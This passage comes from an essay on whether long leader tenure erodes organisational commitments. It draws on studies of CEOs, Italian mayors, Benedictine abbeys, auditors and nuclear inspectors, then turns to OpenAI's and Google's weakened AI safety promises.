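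The result for board chairs is good evidence against the simple idea that power makes leaders careless about safety. The result for founders is hard to reconcile with stewardship theory, which implies that founders identify with their company more than anyone else does. The founder result is also more relevant to AI, since founders run several of the leading developers. However, founder-led companies may differ from others in ways that affect injuries, such as age and speed of growth, so the founder may not be the cause.

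Injury rates are also hard to interpret because employers usually record the injuries themselves. Haga and colleagues reason that powerful chief executives are better at getting employees to take safety seriously. Such executives might also be better at discouraging employees from reporting injuries such as a sprained back. Either would lower the recorded rate, and hospital records or insurance claims would help to tell them apart. Even an accurate injury rate measures frequent, visible harm to a company's own staff, while AI safety commitments mostly concern rare harm to other people.

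*Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes* (Kutter, 2022) covers a broader set of offences, including breaches of workplace safety and environmental rules. Kutter used records from more than 50 US federal agencies, covering 28,590 violations by listed companies from 2000 to 2018 and about $57 billion in penalties. Violations differed systematically from one chief executive to another. These differences made up at least 56 per cent of the variation in the number of violations that the model could explain, rather than of all variation.

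Kutter found that chief executives who were better at generating revenue or stock-market value had more non-financial violations. Among companies with at least one violation, a chief executive whose ability was one standard deviation above average had 2.1 per cent more violations and 9.4 per cent higher penalties. Kutter found no such relation for financial misconduct. These results show that it matters who leads a company, but they are little help in deciding how long that person should stay. They also suggest that a board that judges a chief executive by financial results may be keeping someone with a worse safety record.

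### Company value over a chief executive's tenure

If leaders become less suited to their jobs over time, the value of their companies might fall. Brochet, Limbach and colleagues (2019), in *CEO tenure and firm value*, looked for this pattern in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies. They found that a company's value rises during a chief executive's early years, peaks, and then falls, though the timing of the peak varied considerably.

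| Companies or chief executives | When value peaks |
|---|---|
| Average company | After 10 to 12 years |
| Companies in fast-changing industries | After 8.6 years |
| Companies in stable industries | After 13.8 years |
| Less adaptable chief executives | After about 10 years |
| Generalists, or chief executives hired from outside | No peak, as value continues to rise with tenure |

Brochet and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to learning, and the fall to a growing mismatch between the leader's skills and the company's needs. A chief executive who was ideal for one technology may be a poor choice for the next, and by then may be hard to remove.

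To test whether tenure itself was responsible, the researchers looked at how share prices reacted when chief executives died suddenly between 1950 and 2012. Neither the board nor the leader chooses the timing of a sudden death, and the successor starts with no tenure. If long-serving chief executives have become a burden, share prices should fall when a fairly new one dies and rise when a long-serving one does. The results matched this pattern, but they measure what investors expected rather than what the successors achieved.

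Another of their tests bears more directly on external checks. Some American states have laws that make it harder for an outsider to buy a company and replace its management. Where takeovers were harder, the company's value began to fall earlier in the chief executive's tenure. A hostile bidder is an external check because the leaders do not choose the bidder and the bidder can remove them, so this is some evidence that long tenure does more harm when a check is weaker. But bidders look for companies that make too little money, so the threat of a takeover would not protect an expensive safety rule.

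Brochet and colleagues also examined how honestly companies reported their results. Companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later under new and very long-serving chief executives than under those in between. Earnings smoothing (using accounting choices to make profits look steadier than they are) increased with tenure. The researchers think some chief executives use it to hide their declining contribution. If so, outsiders get a less accurate picture of the company as the chief executive's contribution declines, which is about when they most need an accurate one.

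Brochet and colleagues say their study doesn't support a fixed limit on tenure, because many chief executives leave before the peak and the right time to leave depends on the company. They also warn researchers against using tenure as a proxy for entrenchment, since value rises for years even as leaders become harder to replace. AI is a fast-changing industry, so the 8.6-year figure is probably the most relevant. Anthropic's founders had led it for nearly six years by late 2026, which would put them on the rising side of the curve. But the curve describes value to shareholders rather than safety.

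### Italian mayors and the price of public works

In all these company studies, boards and chief executives influence how long the chief executive stays. Italian towns offer better evidence about cause and effect, because close elections and a change in the law gave some mayors more time in office than others. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci analysed 28,058 auctions for public works, such as roads and schools, held between 2000 and 2005 during 5,481 mayoral terms.

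In these auctions, a town engineer estimates the cost of the work, which sets the most the town will pay. Firms then offer a percentage discount from that maximum. The town excludes extreme offers and accepts the highest discount that remains, so a smaller winning discount means a more expensive road. The average auction had 21 bidders and a winning discount of about 13 per cent.

Coviello and Gagliarducci first compared towns where a mayor seeking another term narrowly won with towns where the mayor narrowly lost. Luck often decides such close elections, so the two groups should be similar except that the first has an experienced mayor and the second a new one. The comparison covered 12,687 auctions.

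The second method used a reform of March 1993, which limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier. Someone who first became mayor shortly before the reform could therefore serve three terms, while someone who first became mayor shortly after it could serve only two. By the time of the auctions, mayors from before the reform had served almost one full term more on average, largely because of the reform's date, which they had not chosen. Coviello and Gagliarducci used this difference to estimate the effect of an additional term.

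Under most term limits, the longest-serving politicians are also in their last term, so researchers cannot tell whether they behave differently because of their experience or because they no longer need votes. Under the Italian reform, some second-term mayors could run again and others could not, so researchers could separate the two effects.

| Effect of one more term in office | Close elections | 1993 reform |
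|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | 11.5 per cent lower | 16.7 per cent lower |
| Winning discount | 5.7 per cent lower | 9.9 per cent lower |
| Largest share of auctions won by one firm | 25.6 per cent higher | 36.7 per cent higher |
| Chance that a local firm wins | About 5 per cent higher, but uncertain | No clear effect |

The cost to taxpayers was small. Coviello and Gagliarducci estimated from the close elections that an additional term for the mayor added about €3,426, or roughly 0.6 per cent, to the cost of an average €540,000 project. The fall in competition and the concentration of work in one firm are more striking.

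Public works finished about a month later with each additional term a mayor served, and long-serving mayors also paid more for standardised goods and services in almost every version of the test. This suggests that experienced mayors weren't simply paying for better work. Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence that any mayor did anything wrong, but they think the most likely explanation is collusion, because a mayor and a contractor need time to learn that they can trust each other with a secret.

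The study did find that mayors could gain control through the manager they appoint from the town's staff to run each auction. With each additional term, the share of auctions run by the most frequently used manager rose by about a fifth. This resembles the finding about executives appointed during a chief executive's tenure, because in both cases the people best placed to notice a problem increasingly owe their position to the leader.

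The evidence from close elections has some weak points. A popular mayor wins easily, so one who only just wins may be worse than the typical mayor seeking re-election. Coviello and Gagliarducci accept that voters might be choosing between a mediocre mayor they know and a challenger they don't. The estimate for the number of bidders is also very uncertain unless they adjust for other characteristics of the towns, auctions and mayors. They also repeated the test at margins of victory where tenure does not change, and where they should therefore have found no effects. They found one, on the share of auctions that went to a single firm, which makes the largest of the close-election results less trustworthy. The evidence from the 1993 reform doesn't depend on close elections, and its similar results are the main reason to believe the general pattern.

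The comparison is mostly between first and second terms, so it covers mayors with under ten years in office rather than leaders who stay for decades. These mayors also faced outside checks, since voters could remove them, the council had to approve contracts, and towns had to disclose who had bid and how much. The results suggest that long tenure does modest damage even where checks exist. They can't show whether the damage would be greater without checks, which is the most important part of the claim.

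### Leaders who last are not typical

Outside the mayors study, most comparisons between new and long-serving leaders involve different people, and those who last may have been different from the start. Suppose 100 chief executives take office in the same year. Twenty are careless and break a safety rule in 10 per cent of years, while the other 80 break one in 2 per cent, so the average is 3.6 per cent. Over the next five years, boards dismiss half of the careless ones, and the rate for everyone who remains rises by half a percentage point because of their tenure. The average among the 90 who remain is now 3.4 per cent. A researcher who compared new and long-serving chief executives would conclude that tenure had made them safer, even though it had made everyone who stayed less safe.

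If boards keep chief executives who deliver good financial results, the opposite bias can arise, and long tenure can look harmful. Suppose that breaking safety rules raises profits, so boards keep all 20 careless chief executives and replace half of the careful ones. The average among the 60 who remain rises to 4.7 per cent, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Kutter's finding that financially able chief executives had more non-financial violations suggests this could happen in practice.

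Researchers have tried to reduce both errors. Brochet and colleagues, for example, still found the inverted U when they excluded the years around forced departures. The Italian data give a rough idea of how much of tenure's effect selection can hide. Among all mayors, one more term was associated with about 9 per cent fewer bidders, compared with 11.5 per cent fewer among mayors in close elections. Coviello and Gagliarducci attribute such gaps to voters' tendency to re-elect mayors who run auctions well.

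Undetected misconduct is a smaller problem in the Italian data than in the company studies, because Italian towns record the bids in every auction, whether or not anybody suspects the mayor. Enforcement records include only the breaches somebody found, possibly years later. A problem discovered in a new leader's first year may have begun under the previous leader, so the wrong person can look careless. For AI companies, the equivalent of the Italian data would be a complete record of how long testing lasted before every release, kept in the same way under every leader.

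### Tenure, policy age and the calendar

Even a complete record of one company under one leader would not be enough. Suppose an observer records the following about the company that promised four weeks of outside testing before every release.

| Calendar year | Chief executive's year in office | Policy's year in force | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4th | 1st | 4 |
| 2025 | 5th | 2nd | 3 |
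| 2026 | 6th | 3rd | 2 |

Testing gets a week shorter each year, and there are at least three possible explanations. The chief executive may have grown careless or harder to challenge. The policy may have aged, as staff found ways around it or its tests stopped suiting newer models. Or circumstances may have changed between 2024 and 2026, as rivals got stronger and models more capable. The first three columns all rise by one each year, so no statistical method can separate their effects. Ten more years of data from the same company, under the same leader and policy, would have the same problem.

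Coviello and Gagliarducci could separate the effect of tenure from changes over time because Italian towns hold elections in different years. In 2002, some mayors were in their first term and others in their third, but all shared the same national economy and procurement law. Far fewer such comparisons are possible among AI companies. Researchers can compare, in the same year, two developers whose leaders have different tenures, but the developers also differ in size, products and investors.

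A change of leader would be more informative. Suppose the company appoints a new chief executive in 2027 and keeps the policy. The new leader is in their first year, while the policy is in its fourth and competition continues. If testing returned to four weeks, the old leader's long tenure would be a plausible cause of the earlier shortening. If testing fell to one week, the age of the policy or competition would be a more likely cause. Researchers would need to see the same result at several companies, because a single new leader may be unusually careful or may have arrived just after a scandal.

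## How long-lived institutions checked their leaders

Benedictine abbots traditionally held office for life, yet many abbeys lasted for centuries under the same written rule. This suggests that long tenure alone is not enough to destroy a commitment. Abbeys also had ways of restraining an abbot, so their history helps answer whether checks make a long tenure safer, which the company studies could not settle.

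### Why abbeys closed

In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (2008), Katja Rost, Inauen and colleagues asked what companies could learn from monasteries. (This is not the Rost who compared arrangements for governing AI.) They listed all 133 men's Benedictine abbeys that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys had lasted 604 years on average.

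The researchers then made three adjustments:

1. They ignored the years before 1000, because a distinctly Benedictine way of life had not yet developed.
2. They did not treat a temporary closure as the end of an abbey, since monks can carry on as a community without their building.
3. They counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two organisations.

Ettal in Bavaria, for example, ran from 1332 to 1803 and reopened in 1907. Before the adjustments it counted as one abbey lasting 571 years, and afterwards as two, lasting 471 and 100 years. The 150 foundations on the adjusted list lasted 463 years on average.

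| What happened | Foundations | Share | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 17% | 287 |
| Voluntary closure | 6 | 4% | 540 |
| Outside events, such as the Reformation or the state's seizure of church property | 79 | 53% | 568 |
| Mismanagement, including debt, poor discipline and a lack of recruits | 20 | 13% | 387 |
| Change into a collegiate church | 11 | 7% | 313 |
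| Control failure, including hostile takeover | 9 | 6% | 325 |

Rost and colleagues attribute the last three rows, which total 40 foundations (about 26 per cent), to failures of internal governance. They consider this figure a maximum.

Rost and colleagues classify some abbey closures as outside events, but accept that an abbey's wealth or poor reputation may have helped bring them on. Weissenohe, for instance, closed in 1554 during the Reformation, but it also had debts, bad discipline and trouble finding recruits, so classifying its closure meant deciding which cause counted.

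Closures by outsiders also hide failures that would have happened later. Suppose 100 abbeys are so badly run that each would collapse after 700 years. If a ruler closes 60 of them in year 500, the records will show only 40 failures of governance. Of the 125 foundations that did close, 32 per cent had governance failures.

Survival is also a poor measure of whether an abbey kept its commitments. Benedictine monks may not own private property, but 11 abbeys became collegiate churches, whose members may. Rost and colleagues think the leaders of these abbeys mostly wanted wealth. The organisations continued to exist but gave up a central promise. An abbey could also last for centuries while its monks quietly lived in luxury, and the study would count it as a success.

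### What an abbot could not do alone

An abbot ran both the religious life and the finances of his house, but the monks who had taken final vows elected him, with one vote each. A monk could take those vows only after several months as a guest, a year's probation, three years under temporary vows and the community's approval. The voters had therefore usually lived with a candidate for years. Some abbeys have recently replaced life terms with 12-year terms.

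The monks also voted on new members and on important business decisions, such as a large purchase. Long-serving chief executives gain control partly by appointing the people around them, and the vote on new members limited an abbot's ability to do the same. After 30 years under one abbot, most of the voters would have joined during his time, but the community had admitted each of them. The abbot chose his deputy, the prior, but the monks could reject his choice. *Sustainability for centuries* (Feldbauer-Durstmueller, 2012) describes the prior in Austrian abbeys as more an assistant to the abbot than a check on him.

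An abbot also could not rewrite the Rule of St Benedict, a sixth-century text that governs life in every Benedictine house. AI companies, however, can all revise their frontier safety frameworks. Practice still eroded under the fixed text, and at times individual monks owned a great deal. But the text gave reformers a standard to go back to, and Rost and colleagues believe this kept abbeys from drifting further.

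A safety policy for a new technology could not stay fixed for as long as rules about prayer and property, which can remain useful for 1,500 years. A test for dangerous AI capabilities may be out of date in two years. An AI company could still let its staff update the tests while requiring someone else's consent to change the safety commitment the tests are meant to uphold.

Rost and colleagues attribute much of the abbeys' stability to internal controls, meaning shared values, careful selection and the monks' votes. They argue that outside control can weaken people's motivation if it feels like distrust, as stewardship theory also holds. But the abbeys in the study all had much the same system, so the study couldn't compare them with abbeys that lacked it. Land, donations and Church protection might explain the abbeys' long lives equally well. The researchers also warn that close communities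 are prone to groupthink and to blind trust in a dominant leader.

### Good and bad abbots at Engelberg

*A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) compares long-serving abbots with short-serving ones, which the study of 133 abbeys does not do. It covers one abbey, Engelberg in the Swiss Alps, which dates from 1120. The researchers classed an abbot as good if historical chronicles described him with words like "exemplary" or "energetic", and as bad if they used words like "incompetent". This gave them 36 good abbots and 13 bad ones. The other comparisons in the table use slightly fewer abbots because some information is missing.

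| | Good abbots | Bad abbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in office | 19.4 years | 7.5 years |
| Outsiders interfered in the election | 11% | 64% |
| Came from another Benedictine abbey | 18% | 40% |
| Poor or unremarkable record before election | 6% | 70% |

According to the chronicles, Johann Strin, abbot from 1442 to 1450, wasted the abbey's fortune and spent more time with women in Lucerne than in his monastery. The people of the valley revolted in 1488 while Ulrich Stalder, whom the chronicles call lazy and careless, was abbot, and a year later he no longer held the office.

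None of the 13 bad abbots lasted more than 12 years, while 27 of the 36 good ones did. Inauen and colleagues say this is because visiting inspectors and pressure from the monks forced bad abbots out. If so, the figures don't contradict the claim that long tenure does harm, because they reflect which abbots lasted rather than what years in office did to them. The company studies have the same problem.

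The ratings cannot show whether good abbots stayed good. Each abbot gets one rating for his whole time in office, so a man who governed well for 25 years and carelessly for the next five would probably count as good. The chronicles may also be biased in the abbots' favor, since the abbey published one of the two main histories the researchers used.

The Swiss Benedictine Congregation, the association of abbeys that inspects Engelberg, was founded in 1602. Inauen and colleagues did not compare the abbots who took office before and after that year, but the abbots' dates make this possible. Twelve of the 30 rated abbots who took office before the founding were bad, compared with one of the 19 who took office later. The later abbots also served longer, about 20 years on average compared with 14. We would expect this pattern if a check made long tenure safer.

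Other explanations are possible, though. Inauen and colleagues say that abbots faced much heavier demands in the sixteenth century than in the following centuries. They also left Benedikt Keller, abbot from 1619, unrated, even though they describe him elsewhere as greedy for power and report that the Congregation had to deal with him. Counting him as a bad abbot would bring the total to two out of 20.

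Outsiders had interfered in the elections of seven of the 11 bad abbots for whom this is known, but only three of the 28 good ones. The outsiders often had political aims, and they knew the candidates less well than the monks did. Abbeys already in trouble may also have invited interference, so outsiders may not have caused all of the harm. Still, it seems safer to let outsiders inspect and remove a leader than to let them install their own.

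### Visitors from the same order

The Congregation does most of its checking through visitations, in which people from outside a religious house come to inspect it. Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues (2015), in *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures*, describe how a visitation works across the Catholic orders:

1. The visitors announce that they are coming, and may send a questionnaire in advance.
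2. They talk at length with the leader, and then with every member individually.
3. They examine the finances, sometimes with help from professional auditors.
4. They discuss their findings with the leader before presenting them to the whole community, which works out what to change.

Benedictine houses have a visitation every 5.3 years on average, and Jesuit houses every 1.2 years. If a leader's conduct worsens at a random moment, the next visitors will arrive, on average, about two years and eight months later in a Benedictine house and seven months later in a Jesuit one. A visitation takes between three and seven days in a community of about a dozen people.

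A visitation nearly passes the four tests for an external check on an abbot. He does not choose the visitors and cannot abolish the visits, and the visitors can question everyone in his house. The order gives them broad authority, although at Benedictine abbeys they mainly try to make the monks reflect. But the visitors are not independent of the order. The abbots of a region run the Congregation together, so an abbot who writes a harsh report about a neighbour may later have that neighbour's colleagues as visitors at his own house.

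Two practices weaken visitations. The second-in-command often checks whether a community carries out the visitors' recommendations, and in a Benedictine abbey that person is the prior, whom the abbot chooses. Visitors also promise secrecy. The Franciscans' statutes forbid a visitor to name friars about whom he has learned something harmful. Secrecy may encourage people to speak openly, but it can also keep knowledge of serious wrongdoing inside the order.

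Visitors who miss problems can mislead researchers too. In 2007 Benno Malfèr, chief visitor of the Swiss abbeys for the previous eight years, told Rost and colleagues that he could not remember any trouble with mismanagement or personal enrichment. They took this as support for their view that governance problems in modern abbeys were negligible. In 2010 many cases of child sexual abuse in the Catholic Church came to light in the German-speaking countries, and Benedictine and Jesuit institutions were among the worst affected.

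Malfèr may well have been right about the Swiss abbeys' finances, and Switzerland had fewer of the abuse cases. But the researchers based their conclusion about abbeys in general partly on what inspectors remembered, and a clean record was weak evidence of good conduct until people outside the orders started to look.

### What the visitors looked at

After the scandals, Inauen and colleagues tested whether some kinds of visitation worked better than others. They had surveyed 216 men's communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and received 106 usable replies, mostly from the communities' leaders. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the importance of visitations at an average of 3.46 for controlling finances and 4.13 for controlling rules and spiritual life. The researchers then divided the communities into two roughly equal groups, according to which kind of control had more relative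 weight.

They compared these answers with two measures of misconduct. Media reports showed that 14 of the communities had had abuse cases involving a substantial number of victims and perpetrators. The leaders had also reported serious violations of other rules, such as broken vows or wasted assets. About a quarter of the communities had at least one of these problems.

| Feature of the visitations | Abuse cases alone | Abuse or other serious violations |
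|---|---|---|
| More weight on rules and spiritual life than on finances | Fewer, but only weak evidence | Fewer, with strong statistical evidence |
| More frequent visits | Fewer, but only weak evidence | No clear relation |
| Visitors also try to strengthen the community's identity | Fewer, but only weak evidence | Fewer, with moderate evidence |

"Weak evidence" here means a pattern this strong would appear by chance up to one time in ten. For the combined measure, the result for rules and spiritual life would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred.

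The results suggest that what inspectors examine may matter more than how often they visit. This is plausible, because an inspector who spends three days on the accounts is unlikely to learn how teachers treat their pupils. Similarly, an auditor who checks an AI company's governance documents could miss that the company had skipped a safety test.

However, the study is weak evidence that visitations prevented anything. Its statistical model for abuse used 12 explanatory factors to account for only 14 affected communities, so the estimates could change a great deal if one or two communities were different. Inauen and colleagues say that the communities answered just before the scandals broke, but replies arrived from November 2009 to July 2010, and the scandals reached the front pages in spring 2010. Some leaders may have described their visitations differently once reporters were asking questions.

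A bigger problem is that much of the abuse that came to light in 2010 had happened decades earlier. At the Jesuits' Canisius-Kolleg in Berlin, where the German scandal began, it dated mainly from the 1970s and 1980s. A visitation style that a leader described in 2010 can't have prevented abuse in 1980 unless it was already in use then. Inauen and colleagues call their results preliminary.

They also assume that many members of the affected communities knew what was happening and kept quiet. Visitors who interviewed every member individually were in a good position to hear about it. Either the interviews failed to uncover it, or the order found out and neither acted nor told anyone who would. In both cases, the orders needed oversight from people who did not share their interest in avoiding a scandal.

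### Genoa hires a stranger

From 1194 until about 1350, Genoa hired a podestà, a nobleman from another city, to govern it. *Self-Enforcing Political Systems and Economic Growth* (1998), by the economic historian Avner Greif, explains why this worked. Between 1164 and 1194, the city's leading clans had often been at war with each other, according to adambrown.info's *Greif*, a reader's notes on his argument.

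The podestà usually served for one year and brought his own judges and soldiers. To keep him from forming local ties, the Genoese barred him and his close relatives from marrying into local families, buying property or doing business in the city. At the end of the year he had to wait while officials examined his conduct, and he could lose money if they found fault. Then he had to leave and stay away for several years.

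In Greif's account, the podestà kept the peace by making it unprofitable to attack. If one clan attacked another, he would join the defenders, and together they would be stronger than the attacker. The attacker might offer him a bribe to stay out, but once it controlled the city it would have no reason to pay him, so he did better to keep the peace and collect his salary. His force was too small to seize power by itself.

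If collusion develops slowly, as the study of Italian mayors suggested, a one-year term leaves little time for it. But a term that short also means the city's chief official is always new to the job. That might be acceptable for keeping the peace between clans, but it would be a serious drawback for someone overseeing a nuclear reactor or an AI laboratory. An AI company could avoid that drawback by applying the podestà's conditions to its inspectors instead of its leaders.

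Greif and David Laitin argue in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004) that Genoa's podestà system contained the rivalry between clans without ending it. Each clan still had reason to build up its strength, and eventually the podestà could no longer balance them.

Venice lasted longer, and its head of state, the doge, served for life. Smith and Al-Bawwab (2016) argue in *Constraining Elites* that its ruling families restrained each other by dividing power, limiting terms of office, holding very complicated elections and requiring oaths. Each doge swore to obey a long list of limits on his power. After he died, inspectors examined his conduct and could fine his heirs.

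The Venetians revised the doge's oath between reigns, when there was no doge to influence the wording. But in most AI companies, the leaders bound by a safety policy also help decide when and how to change it. Venice is only one city, and its wealth and position in a lagoon also helped it survive. Still, it shows that a leader can serve for life under strict limits, provided the leader does not control them.

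### Auditors chosen by the polluter

Outsiders are useful only while they remain independent, and money threatens that independence. In Gujarat, India, many polluting factories needed an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them continued as before. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator made several changes:

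- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

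Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system's problem was the auditors' incentives more than their character. This is the most convincing evidence in this area because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. The evidence from the abbeys and city-states includes no comparable random assignment.

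The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so it can't clearly show which change mattered most. A reform that made only one of these changes might achieve much less, which is a concern where AI companies choose their own outside assessors. The factories also had a reason to care about an honest report because the regulator could close them down. The reform made punishment more likely, which worked because the punishment was already severe.

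A pollution audit is easier to check than an AI safety audit, because a second team can return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Assigning assessors at random and paying them centrally would still remove a reason to favour the company, but it would be harder to tell afterwards whether an assessor had been accurate.

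### How long an inspector should stay

Familiarity can also weaken a check, even if the inspector gets no money from the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants. They learn how the plant works and see problems that a visitor would miss, but they also spend years beside the people they inspect. The NRC has therefore limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

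Earlier NRC guidance limited all resident inspectors to seven years at any one plant, after which they could take their experience to another. An NRC staff paper (1997) shows how hard it is to set such a limit. The commissioners had asked how to balance objectivity against continuity and expertise at a time when resident inspectors were less experienced than before and the number leaving had risen four years in a row.

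In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years because they were still struggling to fill the posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). The change has features of both correction and erosion. The regulator published a specific reason, and an experienced inspector who stays for ten years may protect the public better than an empty post. But it also weakened a safeguard against familiarity to solve a staffing problem. The commissioners asked for a later assessment, which would be more useful if it compared what inspectors find in their ninth year with what their successors find in their first.

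A cheaper safeguard is to send inspectors to another site for a short time. An NRC (2026) procedure requires inspectors stationed at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. This could help against the normalisation of deviance. An inspector who has seen the same leaking valve every day for five years may notice it again after a week at a plant where the valves don't leak.

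Rotating inspectors does not help if the regulator's leadership is the problem. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that parts of the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, were cracking, and wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the desire to reduce the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. The officials who agreed to the delay worked at headquarters, where the limit on inspectors' postings did not apply.

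Financial auditing provides more evidence about rotation, because many countries require some form of auditor rotation. In the United States, the partner in charge of a company's audit must step down from that role after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, although member countries can allow extensions.

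The studies do not agree on whether this helps:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myers, Myers and Omer, *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (2003) | American companies with newer and older auditors | Fewer extreme accounting adjustments where the auditor had stayed longer |
| Carcello and Nagy, *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004) | American companies with and without fraud | Fraud more likely in an audit firm's first three years, with no sign of a rise in long relationships |
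| Lennox, Wu and Zhang, *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) | Chinese audits before and after a compulsory change of partner | More corrections to the accounts in the old partner's last year and the new partner's first |
| Cameran and colleagues, *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) | Italian companies that had to change audit firms | Lower audit quality in the first three years after a change |

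The American studies mostly cover companies that could choose when to change auditors. A company with something to hide may dismiss an auditor who asks too many questions, and if the next auditor misses the fraud, inexperience will seem to be the cause. This problem affects the Chinese and Italian results less, because the law set when companies had to change auditors.

Italian companies had to hire a new audit firm, which started with little knowledge of their business, while Chinese companies could keep the firm and change only the partner, which preserved most of that knowledge. Assessors may need months to understand an AI company's systems, so it would make sense to rotate the people in charge of an assessment more often than the organisation that employs them. The extra corrections in a Chinese partner's last year suggest that rotation may also make inspectors more careful, because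 they know a successor will soon read their files.

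## What happened to safety commitments at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have both weakened or dropped public safety promises under largely the same leaders. Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Sundar Pichai has run Google since 2015, and Demis Hassabis led its AI lab DeepMind from 2010 until August 2026. For most of that time, no outside body inspected either company as regularly as official visitors inspect an abbey.

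| Promise | Date | Who led then | What changed | Stated reason | Who outside could have objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI | 2018 | Altman and other co-founders | Missing from the company's 2026 principles | None for this clause | Nobody whose consent OpenAI needed |
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for research on controlling advanced AI | July 2023 | Altman | Team disbanded in May 2024, reportedly without the computing power | Other teams would take over the work | Nobody who could see how OpenAI used its computers |
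| OpenAI: test models for dangerous powers of persuasion | December 2023 | Altman | Dropped in April 2025 | The harm is not severe enough for the framework | Critics, but nobody with a veto |
| OpenAI: a team to assess catastrophic risks | December 2023 | Altman | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | "Streamlining", according to the report | Critics, but nobody with a veto |
| OpenAI: staff may raise concerns about breaches of its framework | April 2025 | Altman | Three safety researchers dismissed in autumn 2026 | Mishandling of sensitive information | Courts and lawmakers, after the event |
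| Google: an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology | 2014 | Larry Page at Google, Hassabis at DeepMind | Members never named; talks on independence failed in 2021 | None published | The board itself, if it had been active |
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | June 2018 | Pichai | Removed in February 2025 | Global competition and national security | Employees, by protesting |

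### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with too little time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

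This promise addressed competition directly, because keeping it would have taken one company out of the race. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed, so outsiders could rarely show that it had broken the promise.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work, none of which contains the clause. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems before going further. This forecast does not commit OpenAI to cooperate or specify what would trigger cooperation. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain in the document why the clause was missing.

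Desmarais (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and found the company less concerned with AGI than in 2018. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise. Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to it would first have to establish which document applied.

OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This is not erosion by the definition used here, because a mission statement doesn't promise to limit, test or stop anything. The word was also absent from the mission in the 2018 Charter, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

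### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment" over four years. This meant keeping control of AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

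Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, Fortune reported that the team never received what the company had promised. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company had to keep improving its safety work and that it was fine if this delayed releases. Their reply, as Axios quotes it, contains no figure for computing power.

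OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving safety research a smaller and smaller share of its computing power. The promise was for 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Suppose that was 100 units. OpenAI would then have owed the superalignment team 20 units, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If the company later used 1,000 units a year, five would be half a per cent of the total. OpenAI also hadn't said how much the team would get in the first year, so in May 2024 it could still have claimed to have three years left to keep the promise.

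The team lasted ten months after the promise, which is very little time for a leader to gradually become more secure or lose touch. Leike's complaint about products points to commercial pressure. However, the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman during those ten months, so the company's main internal check had also weakened.

### What the 2025 framework dropped

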